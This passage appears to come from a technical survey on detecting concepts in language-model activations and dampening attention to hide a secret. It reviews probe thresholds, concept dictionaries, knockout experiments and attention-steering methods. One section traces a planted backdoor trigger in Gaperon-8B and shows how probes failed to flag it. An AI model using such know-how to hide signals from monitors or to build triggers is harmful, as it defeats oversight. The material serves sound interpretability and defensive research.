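This helps when concepts overlap. Suppose the directions for "larkspur" and "flower" have a cosine similarity of 0.6, and an activation consists only of 10 units of "flower". The dot product gives "larkspur" a score of 6. A dictionary that contains both directions can represent the activation with "flower" alone and give "larkspur" a coefficient near 0. However, a concept that isn't in the dictionary has no coefficient, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their system may miss hazards nobody anticipated.

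### Choosing a threshold

To choose a threshold, the operator needs labelled examples that were not used to build the score. At each candidate threshold, the operator counts how many concept tokens and how many harmless tokens are flagged. A common summary is F1, which combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) with recall (the share of concept tokens flagged). The operator should then test the chosen threshold on further examples, because the best result among many thresholds is partly due to luck.

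Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues searched for a threshold for CAST, an earlier method that decides once whether to steer a whole response. They tried values from 0 to 0.05 in steps of 0.0005, on combinations of up to three layers. The best F1 scores for three models were between 70% and 73%, while a trigger that always fires scores 67% if half the examples are toxic. In Gemma 2, the chosen trigger often failed to fire, and toxicity fell only from 18.5% to 14.1%.

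A threshold that works for sentences can also fail for tokens. Suppose ordinary tokens have an average score of 0 with a standard deviation of 1, a toxic word scores about 10, and each sentence has 20 tokens. A toxic sentence with one such word then averages about 0.5, and a harmless one about 0. A threshold of 0.25 classifies roughly 87% of sentences correctly, but it flags 40% of harmless tokens because individual token scores are much noisier than sentence averages. A threshold of 5 would separate the tokens almost perfectly, but the operator would need token labels to find it.

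### Rare concepts in a long document

Suppose the company's memo grows into a report of 10,000 tokens, of which 20 carry the secret name. The detector catches 95% of those and falsely flags 1% of the rest. On average, it flags 19 of the 20 tokens and about 100 others by mistake, so only 16% of its flags are correct, even though both error rates look low.

For a secret, a missed token is the more serious error. If misses were independent, a detector that catches each token 95% of the time would catch all 20 only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). To catch all 20 in 95% of cases, it would need to catch each token 99.7% of the time.

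Real misses are unlikely to be independent. If the report always spells the name in the same way, the detector may catch nearly every mention or hardly any. Because "Larkspur" has two tokens, the operator can also flag the neighbours of every flagged token, so that a mention escapes only if the detector misses both "Lark" and "spur". If misses were independent, this would catch all ten mentions 97.5% of the time. The actual gain would be smaller, because a context that makes the detector miss one half of the name may well make it miss the other. Flagging neighbours would also produce about three times as many false flags.

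The false flags will probably fall mostly on tokens related to the concept, such as "project" or the names of other flowers, because these are likely to score highest among the harmless tokens. Blocking 1% of the report could therefore remove much of what a user wants to know about the project.

### How well a real gate finds the right tokens

DSAS scales the steering by the probe's output instead of comparing that output with a threshold. If the probe gives a token a probability *h* of being toxic, the new activation is (1 − *h*) · **t** + *h* · *T*(**t**), where **t** is the original activation and *T* is any steering method. At a probability of 0.1, the activation moves a tenth of the way towards its steered value.

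In the main experiments, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues applied DSAS to the output of each attention block, just before the model adds it to the residual stream. DSAS therefore changes the token's own state and doesn't scale its keys or values directly.

With the same limits on lost general ability, adding a fixed steering vector to every token reduced the toxicity of Qwen 2.5 7B from 29.4% to 14.2%, and adding it through the gate reduced toxicity to 9.8%. But a gate could improve the trade-off between toxicity and general ability without picking out the right words, for example by steering less in harmless texts.

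A separate test measured the gate on 2,000 posts in which people had marked the toxic passages. Within toxic posts, its AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.76 for three models. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic token scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. The same probes reached 0.84 to 0.88 on whole comments from the dataset that supplied their training sentences. The change of dataset may explain some of the gap, but finding toxic words is also harder than recognising a toxic comment. The paper describes the result as "preferential rather than exact localization".

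The table gives estimates of what this would mean for the 10,000-token report. We assume that the scores of concept tokens and other tokens follow two bell curves of equal width.

| Detector and threshold | Hits out of 20 | False flags |
|---|---|---|
| The example above (95% detection, 1% false alarms) | 19 | 100 |
| AUROC 0.76, threshold set for 1% false alarms | 2 | 100 |
| AUROC 0.76, threshold set for 95% detection | 19 | 7,400 |

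Under the same assumption, the detector in the example would need an AUROC of about 0.998. DSAS doesn't need to be this accurate, because it only has to steer more strongly at the more toxic tokens. A probe might do much better if it were trained on labelled tokens or for a more distinctive concept than toxicity. Even so, an operator can't assume that a score that works for steering will also work for flagging tokens.

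The probe's probabilities also depend on how common the concept is. On 600 comments, half of them toxic, they matched the observed frequencies to within 5 percentage points on average. On such balanced data, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a comment is toxic. In the report, only one token in 500 carries the name. If the scores of tokens with and without the name were distributed like those of toxic and non-toxic comments, a token with a score of 0.9 would have less than a 2% chance of carrying the name.

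Scaling the dampening by the probe's output, instead of applying a threshold, still relies on the probe to find the right tokens. When Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues added heavy noise to the training activations, the probe's output drifted towards 0.5 and DSAS behaved like ordinary steering at half strength. They consider this a safe fallback, but in a dampening system it would weaken every token by half and leave the secret readable. They also tested a version that reduces the strength to zero as a layer's probe approaches chance accuracy. In a dampening system, that would protect harmless text from a useless probe but leave the secret at full strength.

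In an image generator, the gate mostly restricted its edits to images that contained the target object. But it usually couldn't locate the object within the image, so the blurring meant for the object spread more widely.

### Concept dictionaries

Wen and colleagues designed SAFE-Dict for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. They collected concepts such as "gasoline" and "knife" from the robots' tasks and had a language model write sentences about each one. For each concept, they took the direction along which the activations from those sentences varied most. The language model also rated how harmful each concept was, from 0 to 1.

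Before the robot acts, the software splits the model's final hidden state into concept coefficients and computes the harm score *s* = Σ *w*ᵢ|*z*ᵢ|, where *w*ᵢ is the harm rating of concept *i* and *z*ᵢ is its coefficient. It uses absolute values because the method that finds the concept directions doesn't determine their signs. If *s* exceeds 0.85, the software cuts 60% from each of the eight harmful coefficients that contribute most to the score and leaves the rest of the state unchanged.

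Several mild concepts can together push the sum over a single threshold. A kitchen with a knife, a stove and a bottle of bleach might cross 0.85 even if the robot is only fetching a towel. Weighting concepts by their harm ratings limits this problem. When Wen and colleagues gave every concept the same weight, task success on one household benchmark fell from 59.2% to 52.1%.

With the normal settings, SAFE-Dict cut the rate at which the OpenVLA model carried out dangerous instructions from 84.7% to 7.8%, while success on ordinary tasks fell only from 78.6% to 75.8%. The paper's transfer test is a better guide to unfamiliar material, because the threshold came from sweeps over the paper's own benchmarks. The test applied a dictionary built for one benchmark to another without retuning, and the rate of dangerous actions fell from 73.4% to 27.6%. A dictionary built for the second benchmark lowered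 it to 10.9%, so SAFE-Dict missed more when its dictionary covered the wrong concepts.

Luo and colleagues use a threshold at an earlier stage, labelling an SAE feature undesirable if its direction is close enough to the average direction of the undesirable concepts. While the model generates text, the software removes those features whenever they are active and strengthens desirable ones. Loosening the threshold improved safety at first, but past a certain point it brought in unrelated features, which reduced both safety and general ability. A false positive here is a mislabelled feature, and it affects every prompt that activates it.

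On a set of jailbreak prompts, the system raised the safety score of Qwen2.5-VL 7B from 0.54 to 0.84. Accuracy on a general test of questions about images fell from 54.6% to 52.1%. The model refused 11% of harmless requests that looked risky, compared with 9% without steering and 22% with a safety prompt.

Like DSAS, both systems change the residual stream, not the keys and values. They also score only the state just before the model acts or writes. A high score there shows that information about "gasoline" has reached the end of the prompt, but not which token it came from. A flag raised at the final layer also comes too late to change attention within that pass. An operator therefore can't use their safety results to estimate how many tokens in a prompt a threshold would catch.

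### Which token holds a concept that spans several

Because of the causal mask, the model can combine "Lark" and "spur" only at "spur" or later, perhaps at the full stop after the name. A detector for the complete name could therefore score highest on "spur" or just after it, and miss "Lark".

Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, show how much the choice of token position can matter. They extracted 512 concepts from Llama-3.1-8B, using prompts that began with an instruction such as to play someone who is afraid of marriage. They read each concept from one of four formatting tokens at the end of the prompt. They could steer the model towards 74.5% of the fears they tested when they used the marker that opens the label for the model's reply, but only 9.3% when they used the next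 token, the word "assistant". For moods, a different token worked best, and they could steer the model towards 99.0% of them.

This evidence is indirect, because the four tokens are not parts of a name and the experiment measured steering, not detection. But it suggests that a probe trained at one position may fail at the next. A cautious operator would run the probe on every token of a name and flag the whole name if the highest score passes the threshold.

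The highest score may also fall on a token outside the name. In the banana test, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues saw high scores at points in the answer where the model could have mentioned bananas next. In the Larkspur case, such a score could mean that the token is a relay position that already holds the name, or only that a flower name would fit there.

### Concepts that a probe can decode and concepts that the model uses

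A probe shows that an activation contains information, but not that the model uses that information or the direction the probe found. If the model doesn't use what the probe detects, dampening the flagged tokens may harm the model's performance without providing any protection.

*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* shows how much a model's output can differ from its activations. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B to describe an arctic environment, for example, and in some prompts added "Do not mention white bear". The forbidden words never appeared in its answers, so a filter on the output would have found nothing. Yet at layer 1, the probe's average score was 0.79 when the prompt forbade the concept, 0.76 when it asked for it and 0.16 when it left it out.

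Much of this is expected, since the prohibition itself contains the words "white bear". But the average score was still 0.66 when the prompt forbade only an indirect description, such as "a large white mammal living in arctic regions". Position and layer also mattered. At the prompt's last token, the effect of a direct prohibition peaked at layer 3 and shrank in deeper layers. A threshold applied only to that token in a late layer could therefore miss a concept that is easy to detect elsewhere.

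The researchers call their evidence correlational. Answers written under a prohibition were slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than answers to prompts that left it out. When told not to mention self-harm, for instance, models often wrote about crisis management and safety planning. Because the researchers changed the prompt, the difference shows that the prompt's wording influenced the answer, but not that the influence acted through the direction the probe detects. They could test that by dampening the flagged tokens and checking whether the difference disappears.

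The experiment also points to a conflict between two safeguards. If the company tells the model "Do not mention Larkspur" and also dampens the name, the detector will probably flag the name in the instruction too. The model may then be unable to read the word it has to avoid.

Candussio and colleagues did change the activations. They had Gemma 3 describe the target word on each of 194 Taboo cards without telling it the forbidden words, and at every step they pushed its residual stream away from the SAE features for those words. About 56% of the descriptions followed the rules, compared with 34% without intervention. The rate was 91% when the forbidden words were simply listed in the prompt, and 96% to 98% when they were blocked in the output, depending on the method.

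The rise from 34% to 56% is evidence that changing these directions affects what the model writes. But the researchers judged success by the words in the output, so the result doesn't show whether the concepts also became weaker in the activations. The remaining failures could have several causes. As Candussio and colleagues point out, a feature can represent a concept clearly and still have little influence on the output. They also averaged the features for all the forbidden words on a card. If a card has five words whose directions are equally long and at right angles, the average has only a fifth of the full strength along each direction.

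In a more specific causal test, Wen and colleagues weakened only one concept, such as "gasoline", whenever the harm score crossed the threshold. Dangerous actions involving gasoline fell by 63.5 percentage points, while success on similar harmless tasks fell by 1.7. Across four concepts, the average drops were 57.2 and 1.4 points. The threshold was probably crossed less often on the harmless tasks, which may partly explain the small drop there. The large drop in dangerous actions suggests that the model uses these directions to select actions. The edit came after the last layer, so the test doesn't show which earlier tokens supplied the information.

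For a dampening system, the equivalent test would block the flagged tokens in some runs and the same number of similar but unflagged tokens in others. If the flags are useful, blocking the flagged tokens should remove far more of the concept from the answer. Blocking tokens with low scores would also be useful, because a model can use information that a probe doesn't detect. For example, a trigger can switch a model's language even though language probes miss it.

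## Knockout experiments: where and when a model reads a token

Researchers already block some tokens and see how the answer changes to find out where a model reads information. The results suggest how many heads an operator would have to dampen and how early to start.

### Blocking one position's access to a word

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) introduced attention knockout to study how models recall facts. The researchers tested GPT-2 and GPT-J, two early open models, on about 1,200 sentences each that the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". They then stopped the last position from attending to "Beats Music" in every head of a few neighbouring layers, and moved this window of layers through the network to see where blocking attention mattered.

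Blocking the last position's attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the rest of the sentence ("is owned by") cut the probability by 35% to 45%, and the effect was largest in earlier layers. The last position therefore seems to read those words before it reads the subject.

Blocking attention to a token in a single layer can fail because the last position can read the same token again in the next layer. When Geva and colleagues blocked "is owned by" and similar words in only one layer of GPT-2, the probability of its prediction hardly changed. Their main experiments used windows of nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. Wider windows had larger effects, but they make it harder to tell which layer reads the token, and they disturb the model more.

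In GPT-2, the researchers also tested subjects that span several tokens by blocking every subject token except one. The prediction usually held if the last token was the one left readable, and typically fell by 50% to 100% otherwise. If the same is true of the Larkspur memo, blocking "spur" matters much more than blocking "Lark".

Some of the 60% drop was a side effect of blocking the first token of the prompt. In GPT-like models, blocking that token lowers the probability of the answer whatever the token is, as we would expect if it is an attention sink. When Geva and colleagues left the first token readable, blocking the subject lowered the probability by at most 40%. An operator who tests dampening on a secret at the start of a prompt could likewise mistake this side effect for an effect of dampening the secret.

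### A trigger that many heads read early

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase, the trigger, switches on. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced a harmless backdoor through Gaperon-8B, a 32-layer model. The model's developers had planted a trigger of three Latin words (nine tokens) during pretraining. When an English prompt ends with these words, the model continues in French.

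The main method was activation patching. The researchers ran the model on a prompt with the trigger and saved its activations. They ran it again with noise in place of the trigger, so that the model stayed in English, and copied one saved activation into this second run. They measured the preference for French as the gap between the model's average scores for a set of French tokens and a set of English ones, usually over 100 prompts. The share of this preference that the copied activation restored showed how much of the signal it carried.

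The signal entered the last position's residual stream in layers 3 to 7 and rose most steeply at layers 4 and 5. The researchers then patched each of the 128 heads in layers 3 to 6 separately. No head restored more than about 3% of the preference for French, and the ten strongest together accounted for 20% to 25%.

This result counts against dampening only a few selected heads. No small group of heads accounted for most of the effect, and dampening the ten strongest would leave most of the heads that read the token untouched. The experiment measured what each head could restore alone, not what would remain after blocking ten at once, so we can't tell from it exactly how much French would survive.

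In an appendix, Kulumba and colleagues report an experiment much closer to dampening. They set the trigger tokens' keys and values to zero in chosen layers, so those tokens passed nothing on. Zeroing a block of layers that started at layer 0 kept the model in English, regardless of the block's length. Zeroing only the late layers had no effect. As they extended the late block back towards layer 17, the French signal gradually weakened.

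Layer 0 may matter because the model has to combine the tokens of each Latin word before it can use them. When all nine tokens were shuffled, 12% of prompts still favoured French, compared with 98% for the intact trigger. Rearranging the three whole words made little difference in four of the five possible new orders.

The importance of layer 17 is harder to explain. Patching suggests that the last position has the signal by layer 7, yet the trigger's cache entries still matter at layer 17. Patching layer 17's attention output restored 22% of the preference on average, but the effect varied widely between prompts, and switching that output off didn't reliably stop the French output. The researchers leave the layer's role open. The safe reading for an operator is that most of the transfer happens early and some may happen halfway through the network.

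The transfer was complete by layer 28. Corrupting the states of the first eight trigger tokens from that layer on had almost no effect, but corrupting the ninth, which was also the last position of the prompt, stopped the switch. The final layer's MLP then turned the signal into French words, a step that attention dampening doesn't act on, and accounted for about 63% of the total effect.

### The flag that didn't fire

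In the same study, researchers trained a probe for each layer to detect French, using 30 pairs of French and English sentences. The probes recognised ordinary French at every layer. On triggered prompts, however, the probability they gave for French was near zero through most of the middle and late layers and returned to about 1 only at the last layer.

The last position's state carried the signal at every tested layer. When the researchers replaced that state at any one of these layers with the state from a prompt that had common English words in place of the trigger, about 95% of the preference for French disappeared. A threshold on "French" in the middle layers would therefore have missed a signal that the model needed, and a threshold at the last layer would have caught it too late, with no attention left to dampen.

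Kulumba and colleagues explain this by proposing that the signal lies at right angles to the model's normal direction for French. They concede that the evidence for this is weak. They could define a stable French direction only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the signal is best hidden, different sentence pairs gave directions that agreed poorly. The probes failed whether or not this explanation is right, and shallow nonlinear classifiers failed too.

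An operator could instead train a detector on the Latin words themselves, which might flag them easily, but that requires knowing the trigger in advance. The result suggests that looking for a concept by its usual representation can fail when the prompt contains only a cue for it. In the Larkspur case, such a cue would be a code phrase that leads the model to the project without naming it.

The study covers one model and one trigger. Gaperon also has a trigger for German, but it gave unusable results, probably because German made up less than 1% of the training data. Backdoors that developers or attackers add in fine-tuning, or that produce harmful text, may work differently. The experiment also couldn't test relay positions, because the prompt ended with the trigger and left no text between it and the answer.

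Where the read starts is less certain than where it ends. Replacing the trigger with noise produced garbled text in 6 of 10 test cases, so the researchers repeated the main measurements using common English words instead of noise. The two methods agreed to within about 3 percentage points from layer 7 onward. But at layer 3, patching the last position restored 1% of the French preference with noise and 47% with words. Most of the information behind the French preference may therefore reach the last position at an earlier layer than the noise experiments suggest.

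### Telling a blocked read from a damaged model

A knockout puts a model into a state that never occurred in training, so an answer can get worse because the knockout disrupted something else. To rule this out, researchers block other connections of a similar kind and check that the answer doesn't change.

Floro and Benedetto (2026), in *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*, did this in the base and instruction-tuned versions of four models. One of their questions is whether a festival should hire a Chinese presenter, a Caucasian American presenter, or either one for a talk on Feng Shui. They define binding strength as how much the model's preference moves away from "either" when one of the two people belongs to the culture in question.

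In each model, they found two or three heads in which attention from the person to the cultural item differed between matching and mismatched pairs. Blocking that attention in those heads reduced the binding strength by 9% to 23%. Blocking attention from the unrelated person in the same heads slightly increased the binding strength in the instruction-tuned models. For each instruction-tuned model, they also blocked attention from the original person to the item in 100 random sets of heads from the same layers. The average change was at most 0.2%, and none of the 400 random sets had as large an effect as the chosen heads.

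These controls are good evidence that the heads do this job, although the researchers selected the heads on the same distinction they then tested. Blocking these few heads had a specific effect, but more than three-quarters of the binding strength remained in every model. When the instruction-tuned models wrote out their answers, the knockout lowered the share of cultural questions answered with the related identity by only 2.2 to 4.5 percentage points.

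Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, blocked one kind of attention in every head at once and found a much larger effect. Their model, Laya, is a 28-layer encoder that reads the whole input in both directions and scores a set of options instead of writing text. Each option has a name and a description, and a marker token in front of the option gives its score.

To test whether the model relies on the name or the description, the researchers moved each name onto another option's description. The name "billing" might precede the description of a technical problem. They used two types of question to choose which layers to block, and tested the block on two other types. The table shows results for a version of Laya that they fine-tuned. The middle column covers 160 questions of the two types used for testing, and the last column covers all 320 questions with the names next to their original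 descriptions.

| Attention blocked in layers 14–17 | Follows the misplaced name | Correct with original names |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 90.3% |
| Marker to its option's name | 19.4% | 90.0% |
| Marker to its option's description | 90.6% | 88.4% |
| Marker to the text in question | 76.2% | 90.3% |
| Marker to the other options | 71.9% | 90.3% |
| Marker to the question | 75.0% | 90.9% |

Only the block on the name made the model follow the name much less, and it barely reduced accuracy. Blocking the text in question, which made up 38.5% of the tokens, removed far more connections but hardly changed the result. This is the best evidence among these studies that an operator can block one source in a band of layers without general damage. However, it comes from short synthetic questions and a small encoder, and when the names were in their proper places, the model could also use the description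 to find the right option.

### Why it is hard to choose heads

Khan and colleagues also tested disabling whole heads. They ranked all 448 heads by how much each favoured the name, then replaced the outputs of the top-ranked heads with averages. Disabling 20 heads lowered the rate of following the name from 75.0% to 65.0%. Disabling 80 lowered it to 29.4%, but accuracy with the original names fell from 90.3% to 41.9%, so those heads evidently did more than read names. Blocking one token in all the heads of four layers was a far better way to hide it than disabling the heads that seemed most responsible.

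In Laya, an operator could use attention to names to find the layers that mattered, but not the heads. A four-layer window's attention to names had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the effect of blocking names there, although this figure rests on few independent points because the windows overlapped. For single heads the correlation was 0.01, so even strong attention to the name, which reached 74.8% in one head, did not predict how much the decision depended on a head.

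This weakens the case for selective dampening based on attention maps, such as those that showed attention to a word concentrated in a few of FLUX's heads. These maps show only how strongly each head attends to a word. To find out which heads pass on the word's content, an operator would need to block the word in those few heads, and then in the others.

As with heads, no single layer accounted for the whole effect. Blocking the name in layer 16 alone lowered the rate of following it by 41.2 percentage points across the 320 questions, far more than blocking any other single layer. But blocking layers 14 to 17 lowered it by 50.7 points, and blocking all 28 layers lowered it by about 63. Several layers can read the name, so blocking only layer 16 leaves some of the reading in place.

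### Information that arrives through other tokens

The experiments on GPT-2 and GPT-J blocked only direct reads by the last position. The words between the subject and the answer could still read the subject and pass information about it to the last position. This indirect route can matter a lot in models that answer questions about images, because the question comes after the image and before the answer.

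Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, studied four multimodal models from the LLaVA series. They used questions such as "Which piece of furniture is striated, bed or door?" and kept, for each model, only those it answered correctly. In the 40-layer LLaVA-1.5-13b, stopping the last position from attending to the image made almost no difference for most types of question. Testing only this block could lead an experimenter to conclude wrongly that the model ignores the image.

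Blocking the question's tokens from attending to the image in layers 0 to 4 reduced the probability of the right answer by about 60% on average. The same block around layer 10 caused a second drop of about 21% for four of the six types of question. Blocking the last position from attending to the question mattered mostly in the middle layers, where it reduced the probability by up to about 30%. The image's content therefore moved first into the question's tokens and from there to the last position.

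In the first stage, most of the drop came from blocking parts of the image that did not contain the objects in the question. In the second, most came from blocking the objects themselves. A model may thus read the same source twice for different purposes, and a block that covers only one stage can miss the other.

The Larkspur prompt has the same order as these image prompts, with the secret first and the question last. If the model handles it the same way, stopping only the final question mark from reading "spur" would achieve little, and the operator would have to block every word of the question from reading it too. The fact-recall experiments found substantial direct reading, so the balance between direct reads and relays varies with the task, and an operator can't assume that either dominates.

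### How early the block has to start

The studies also differ on when a model reads a token. The table shows how much of each read would be over by the time a detector reported, assuming it reports after a quarter of the layers (layer 20 of 80, for example) and the software doesn't run the prompt again.

| Model | What reads what | Layers with the largest effects | Finished after a quarter of the layers? |
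|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13b (40 layers) | Question reads image | 0–4 and around 10 | First stage only |
| Gaperon-8B (32 layers) | Last position reads trigger | 3–7 | Mostly |
| The models of Floro and Benedetto (32 to 42 layers) | Person reads cultural item | 7–16 | Barely begun |
| Laya (28 layers) | Marker reads option's name | 14–19 | No |
| GPT-2 and GPT-J (48 and 28 layers) | Last position reads subject | Middle and upper | No |

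A late flag would therefore be useless against the trigger and the first stage of image reading, but it could still prevent much of the factual recall, possibly because the model has to prepare some information before another token can use it. Geva and colleagues found that the early MLPs in GPT-2 add facts about the subject to its last token before the final position collects the answer. The Latin trigger needs less preparation because the model only has to recognise a fixed phrase.

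A secret name in a memo could follow either pattern. The model might copy the name itself into later tokens within a few layers, or it might retrieve the name only when it processes the question. Experiments on facts stored in the model's weights can't settle which happens, because the name appears only in the prompt.

Intuition is an unreliable guide to where and when a model reads a token. Khan and colleagues wrote down 12 predictions before they ran their experiments, and 9 were wrong. They expected Laya to read names in the first third of the network, but blocking there changed the result by less than one percentage point.

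They also tested whether a correction can come too late by copying the internal states of the original, correctly placed names over those of the misplaced names. This restored about 90% of the right option's lead at layer 12, about 20% at layer 20, and none at layer 24. By then the markers held the wrong name in their own states, so correcting the source made no difference. Dampening a token after the last useful read fails for the same reason.

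### Other parts of the model can compensate

Floro and Benedetto note that later layers can partly make up for a component that an experimenter has disabled. Researchers call this self-repair, or the hydra effect, after the title of a 2023 paper by McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues. A knockout measures only the effect that remains after any such repair, so Floro and Benedetto treat their 9% to 23% as a lower bound on what the heads contribute.

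Self-repair hides part of a head's role from someone trying to understand it. But an operator trying to hide a secret cares most about the effect after repair, because that determines what reaches the answer. Choosing which heads to block one at a time can miss backups. A head that does nothing while another head supplies the name may start to affect the answer once the operator blocks that other head. A ranking based on single knockouts would put this backup near the bottom, so the operator would have to block heads in groups and test again after each addition.

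In three of the four instruction-tuned models, Floro and Benedetto also found MLP neurons that pushed the answer towards the related identity. Disabling these neurons and blocking the attention heads together changed the choice of identity 1.4 to 1.7 times as much as blocking the heads alone, but less than the sum of the two separate effects. This suggests that the heads and neurons carry some of the same signal.

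Khan and colleagues found a related pattern that requires no repair. They trained another version of Laya on examples with shuffled names, so that it learned to rely on descriptions. It followed a misplaced name only 11.2% of the time, but the rate rose to 55.9% when the researchers blocked its access to descriptions in layers 14 to 17. In a second model trained this way, the rate rose from 15.9% to 58.1%. Both models still read the names, but the descriptions had a stronger effect on their output.

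A dampened secret could behave the same way. It may have no visible influence while the prompt offers a better basis for the answer, then reappear when a user asks a question that nothing else in the prompt can answer.

### What a drop in probability leaves open

Most knockout studies measure how much less likely one answer, or one kind of answer, becomes. This can show that a connection helps to produce the answer, but not that the information is gone.

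A knockout can be a strong result in a study of information flow and still fail to protect a name. Suppose a model gives "larkspur" a probability of 90%. A knockout that reduces this by 60%, the largest drop that Geva and colleagues found for subjects, leaves 36%. If nine other flower names share the remaining 64% equally, each has about 7%, so "larkspur" is still five times as likely as any of them.

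The Laya experiments contain a real example. On the full set of 951 questions with misplaced names, blocking attention to the names in layers 14 to 17 reduced the rate of following them from 58.8% to 14.5%. This drop makes the block look more complete than it was. Khan and colleagues also ran the model with every description deleted, so that only the names could distinguish the options. The model then chose correctly 83.8% of the time without a block and 61.5% with the same block, while guessing would give about 25%.

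Much of the information in the name was therefore still getting past the block in layers 14 to 17, and the descriptions had hidden this in the first test. Widening the block to layers 12 to 19 reduced the score to 46.9%. Only a block in all 28 layers removed the advantage, reducing the score to 12.7%. The researchers present the block as a diagnostic tool and advise against deploying it, because a name sometimes carries information that the description lacks.

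The probability of "larkspur" can also make a block look more effective than it is. If the block disrupts the model's grammar or changes its answer format, that probability may drop to almost nothing while the name remains available to later tokens. The probability of one word also misses partial leaks, such as the number of letters in the name or the colour of the flower.

A better test would change only the secret. The operator would run the same prompt with "Larkspur" and with other flower names, apply the block each time, and compare the full distribution of answers to many questions. Any systematic difference would be leakage. Some of the questions should be answerable only from the secret, because the Laya results show how easily another source of evidence can mask the remaining leakage.

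### Knockouts in state-space models

Knockouts are harder in state-space models such as Mamba, which have no separate attention weights to set to zero. Each layer updates its running state **x** at every token:

**x**(*t* + 1) = *A*(*t*) · **x**(*t*) + *B*(*t*) · *u*(*t*)

Here *u*(*t*) is the current token's input, *B*(*t*) controls what the layer writes into the state, and *A*(*t*) controls how fast the older contents fade. A further factor, *C*(*t*), controls what the current token reads from the state. The contributions of all earlier tokens have merged by the time a later token reads the state.

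Unrolling the equation separates them again. The influence of token *j* on a later token *i* is the product of what *j* wrote, the fading factors in between, and what *i* reads. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* computes this product for each pair of tokens and sets it to zero for chosen pairs. The calculation is more natural in Mamba-2, whose layers are mathematically equivalent to a form of attention without the softmax.

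*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* blocked one token from all later tokens at once. This coarser knockout is less useful for tracing a particular read, but it is closer to what dampening requires. An operator could multiply what a flagged token writes into the state by a factor below 1, so that every later token reads less of it. The other tokens' contributions to that state would stay the same because there is no softmax.

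On 672 facts that all the tested models knew, blocking the last token's access to the subject lowered the probability of the right answer in Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and GPT-2. The effect was strongest somewhat past the middle of each network. Unlike GPT-2, the Mamba models did not depend strongly on the first token.

When the researchers stopped the last token from reading its own contribution in the final nine layers of Mamba-1, the probability of the right answer rose to nearly 1, even for facts on which the model's confidence had been low. They have no explanation for this. If a flagged token were the last one in the prompt, dampening it in those layers might make the forbidden answer more likely.

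Mamba's channels also differ in how long they retain information. Blocking only the third of channels that retain it longest had about the same effect as blocking all of them, while blocking the third that lose it fastest had little or no effect. An operator could therefore focus on the longest-retaining channels, which are a clearer target than the scattered heads in Gaperon.

Mamba also mixes neighbouring tokens before it updates the running state, so the token after "spur" writes a little of "spur" into the state at its own position. Blocking "spur" alone would leave that part readable, so the operator would have to dampen the next few tokens as well.

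## Steering benchmarks: how reweighting attention changes behaviour and what it costs

Steering methods change attention to alter a model's behaviour, whereas knockout experiments block it to find out what it does. Most steering methods have the opposite aim to dampening. They make the model give more weight to a part of the prompt that the user has marked, which researchers call prompt highlighting. But they edit the same keys, values and attention weights as dampening, and their designers have measured the effects on answers, other abilities and computing requirements.

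### AtMan and PASTA

AtMan, the explanation tool by Deiseroth and colleagues, dampens a token by multiplying its logits by 1 − *f*, with *f* = 0.9. This has the same effect as multiplying the token's key by 0.1. A negative *f* amplifies the token instead.

For tokens similar to the chosen one, the tool multiplies the logit by 1 − *f* · *s*, where *s* is the cosine similarity of the two tokens' initial vectors. It leaves tokens with a similarity below 0.7 unchanged. With *f* = 0.9, a token with a similarity of 0.8 would keep 28% of its logit.

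Deiseroth and colleagues tested AtMan with GPT-J on questions whose answers are short stretches of a paragraph. The tokens with the largest effects when dampened matched the labelled answers with a mean average precision of 73.7%, compared with 72.7% for the best alternative, which needs about twice the memory. Dampening a token therefore tends to affect the answers that depend on it. But the test only ranks tokens by their effect, and doesn't measure how much information from a dampened token the model can still use.

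One of the paper's examples suggests that dampening can do more than hide a word. The model completes "Ben likes to eat burgers and" with "fries". Suppressing "burgers" raises the cross-entropy of "fries", which measures how unexpected it is, from 1.72 to 14.2. If these figures use natural logarithms, the probability of "fries" falls from about 18% to less than one in a million. That is lower than the chance of picking it at random from 50,000 tokens, although "fries" would still be a sensible guess if the model simply couldn't see "burgers". A drop this large could itself reveal a secret, because someone who compared the probabilities of ten flower names could see which one had been suppressed.

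PASTA, from *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2024), edits attention weights after the softmax in selected heads. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives a form of PASTA that multiplies the weight of each highlighted token by a factor α above 1, then rescales all the weights to sum to 1. Because of the rescaling, dividing all the other weights by α instead would give the same result. If the highlighted text has 20% of a head's attention and α is 10, either method raises its share to 71%. With α below 1, the formula dampens the chosen tokens and is identical to the renormalised weight edit in the worked example.

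### Editing keys before attention

PASTA needs the full matrix of attention weights between tokens. Fast attention kernels such as FlashAttention save memory by computing attention in blocks and never storing that matrix, so PASTA can't use them. Li and colleagues avoid this problem with SEKA (Spectral Editing Key Amplification), which edits the keys before the kernel runs.

1. A language model writes short sentences with matching questions, such as one about a portfolio manager who allocates "capital".
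2. The software runs each sentence alone, after its own question, and after an irrelevant question. The question comes first, so the token "capital" can attend to it, and its key changes with the question.
3. For each set of keys that a layer stores, the software computes how the keys from the sentence alone vary together with the keys from each question condition. It splits the result into directions ranked by strength. It keeps the strongest directions for the relevant question and the weakest for the irrelevant one, and builds projection matrices *P*⁺ and *P*⁻ from them.
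4. When a user highlights text, the software replaces each highlighted token's key **k** with **k** + (*g*⁺*P*⁺**k** + *g*⁻*P*⁻**k**) / 2, where *g*⁺ and *g*⁻ set the strength.

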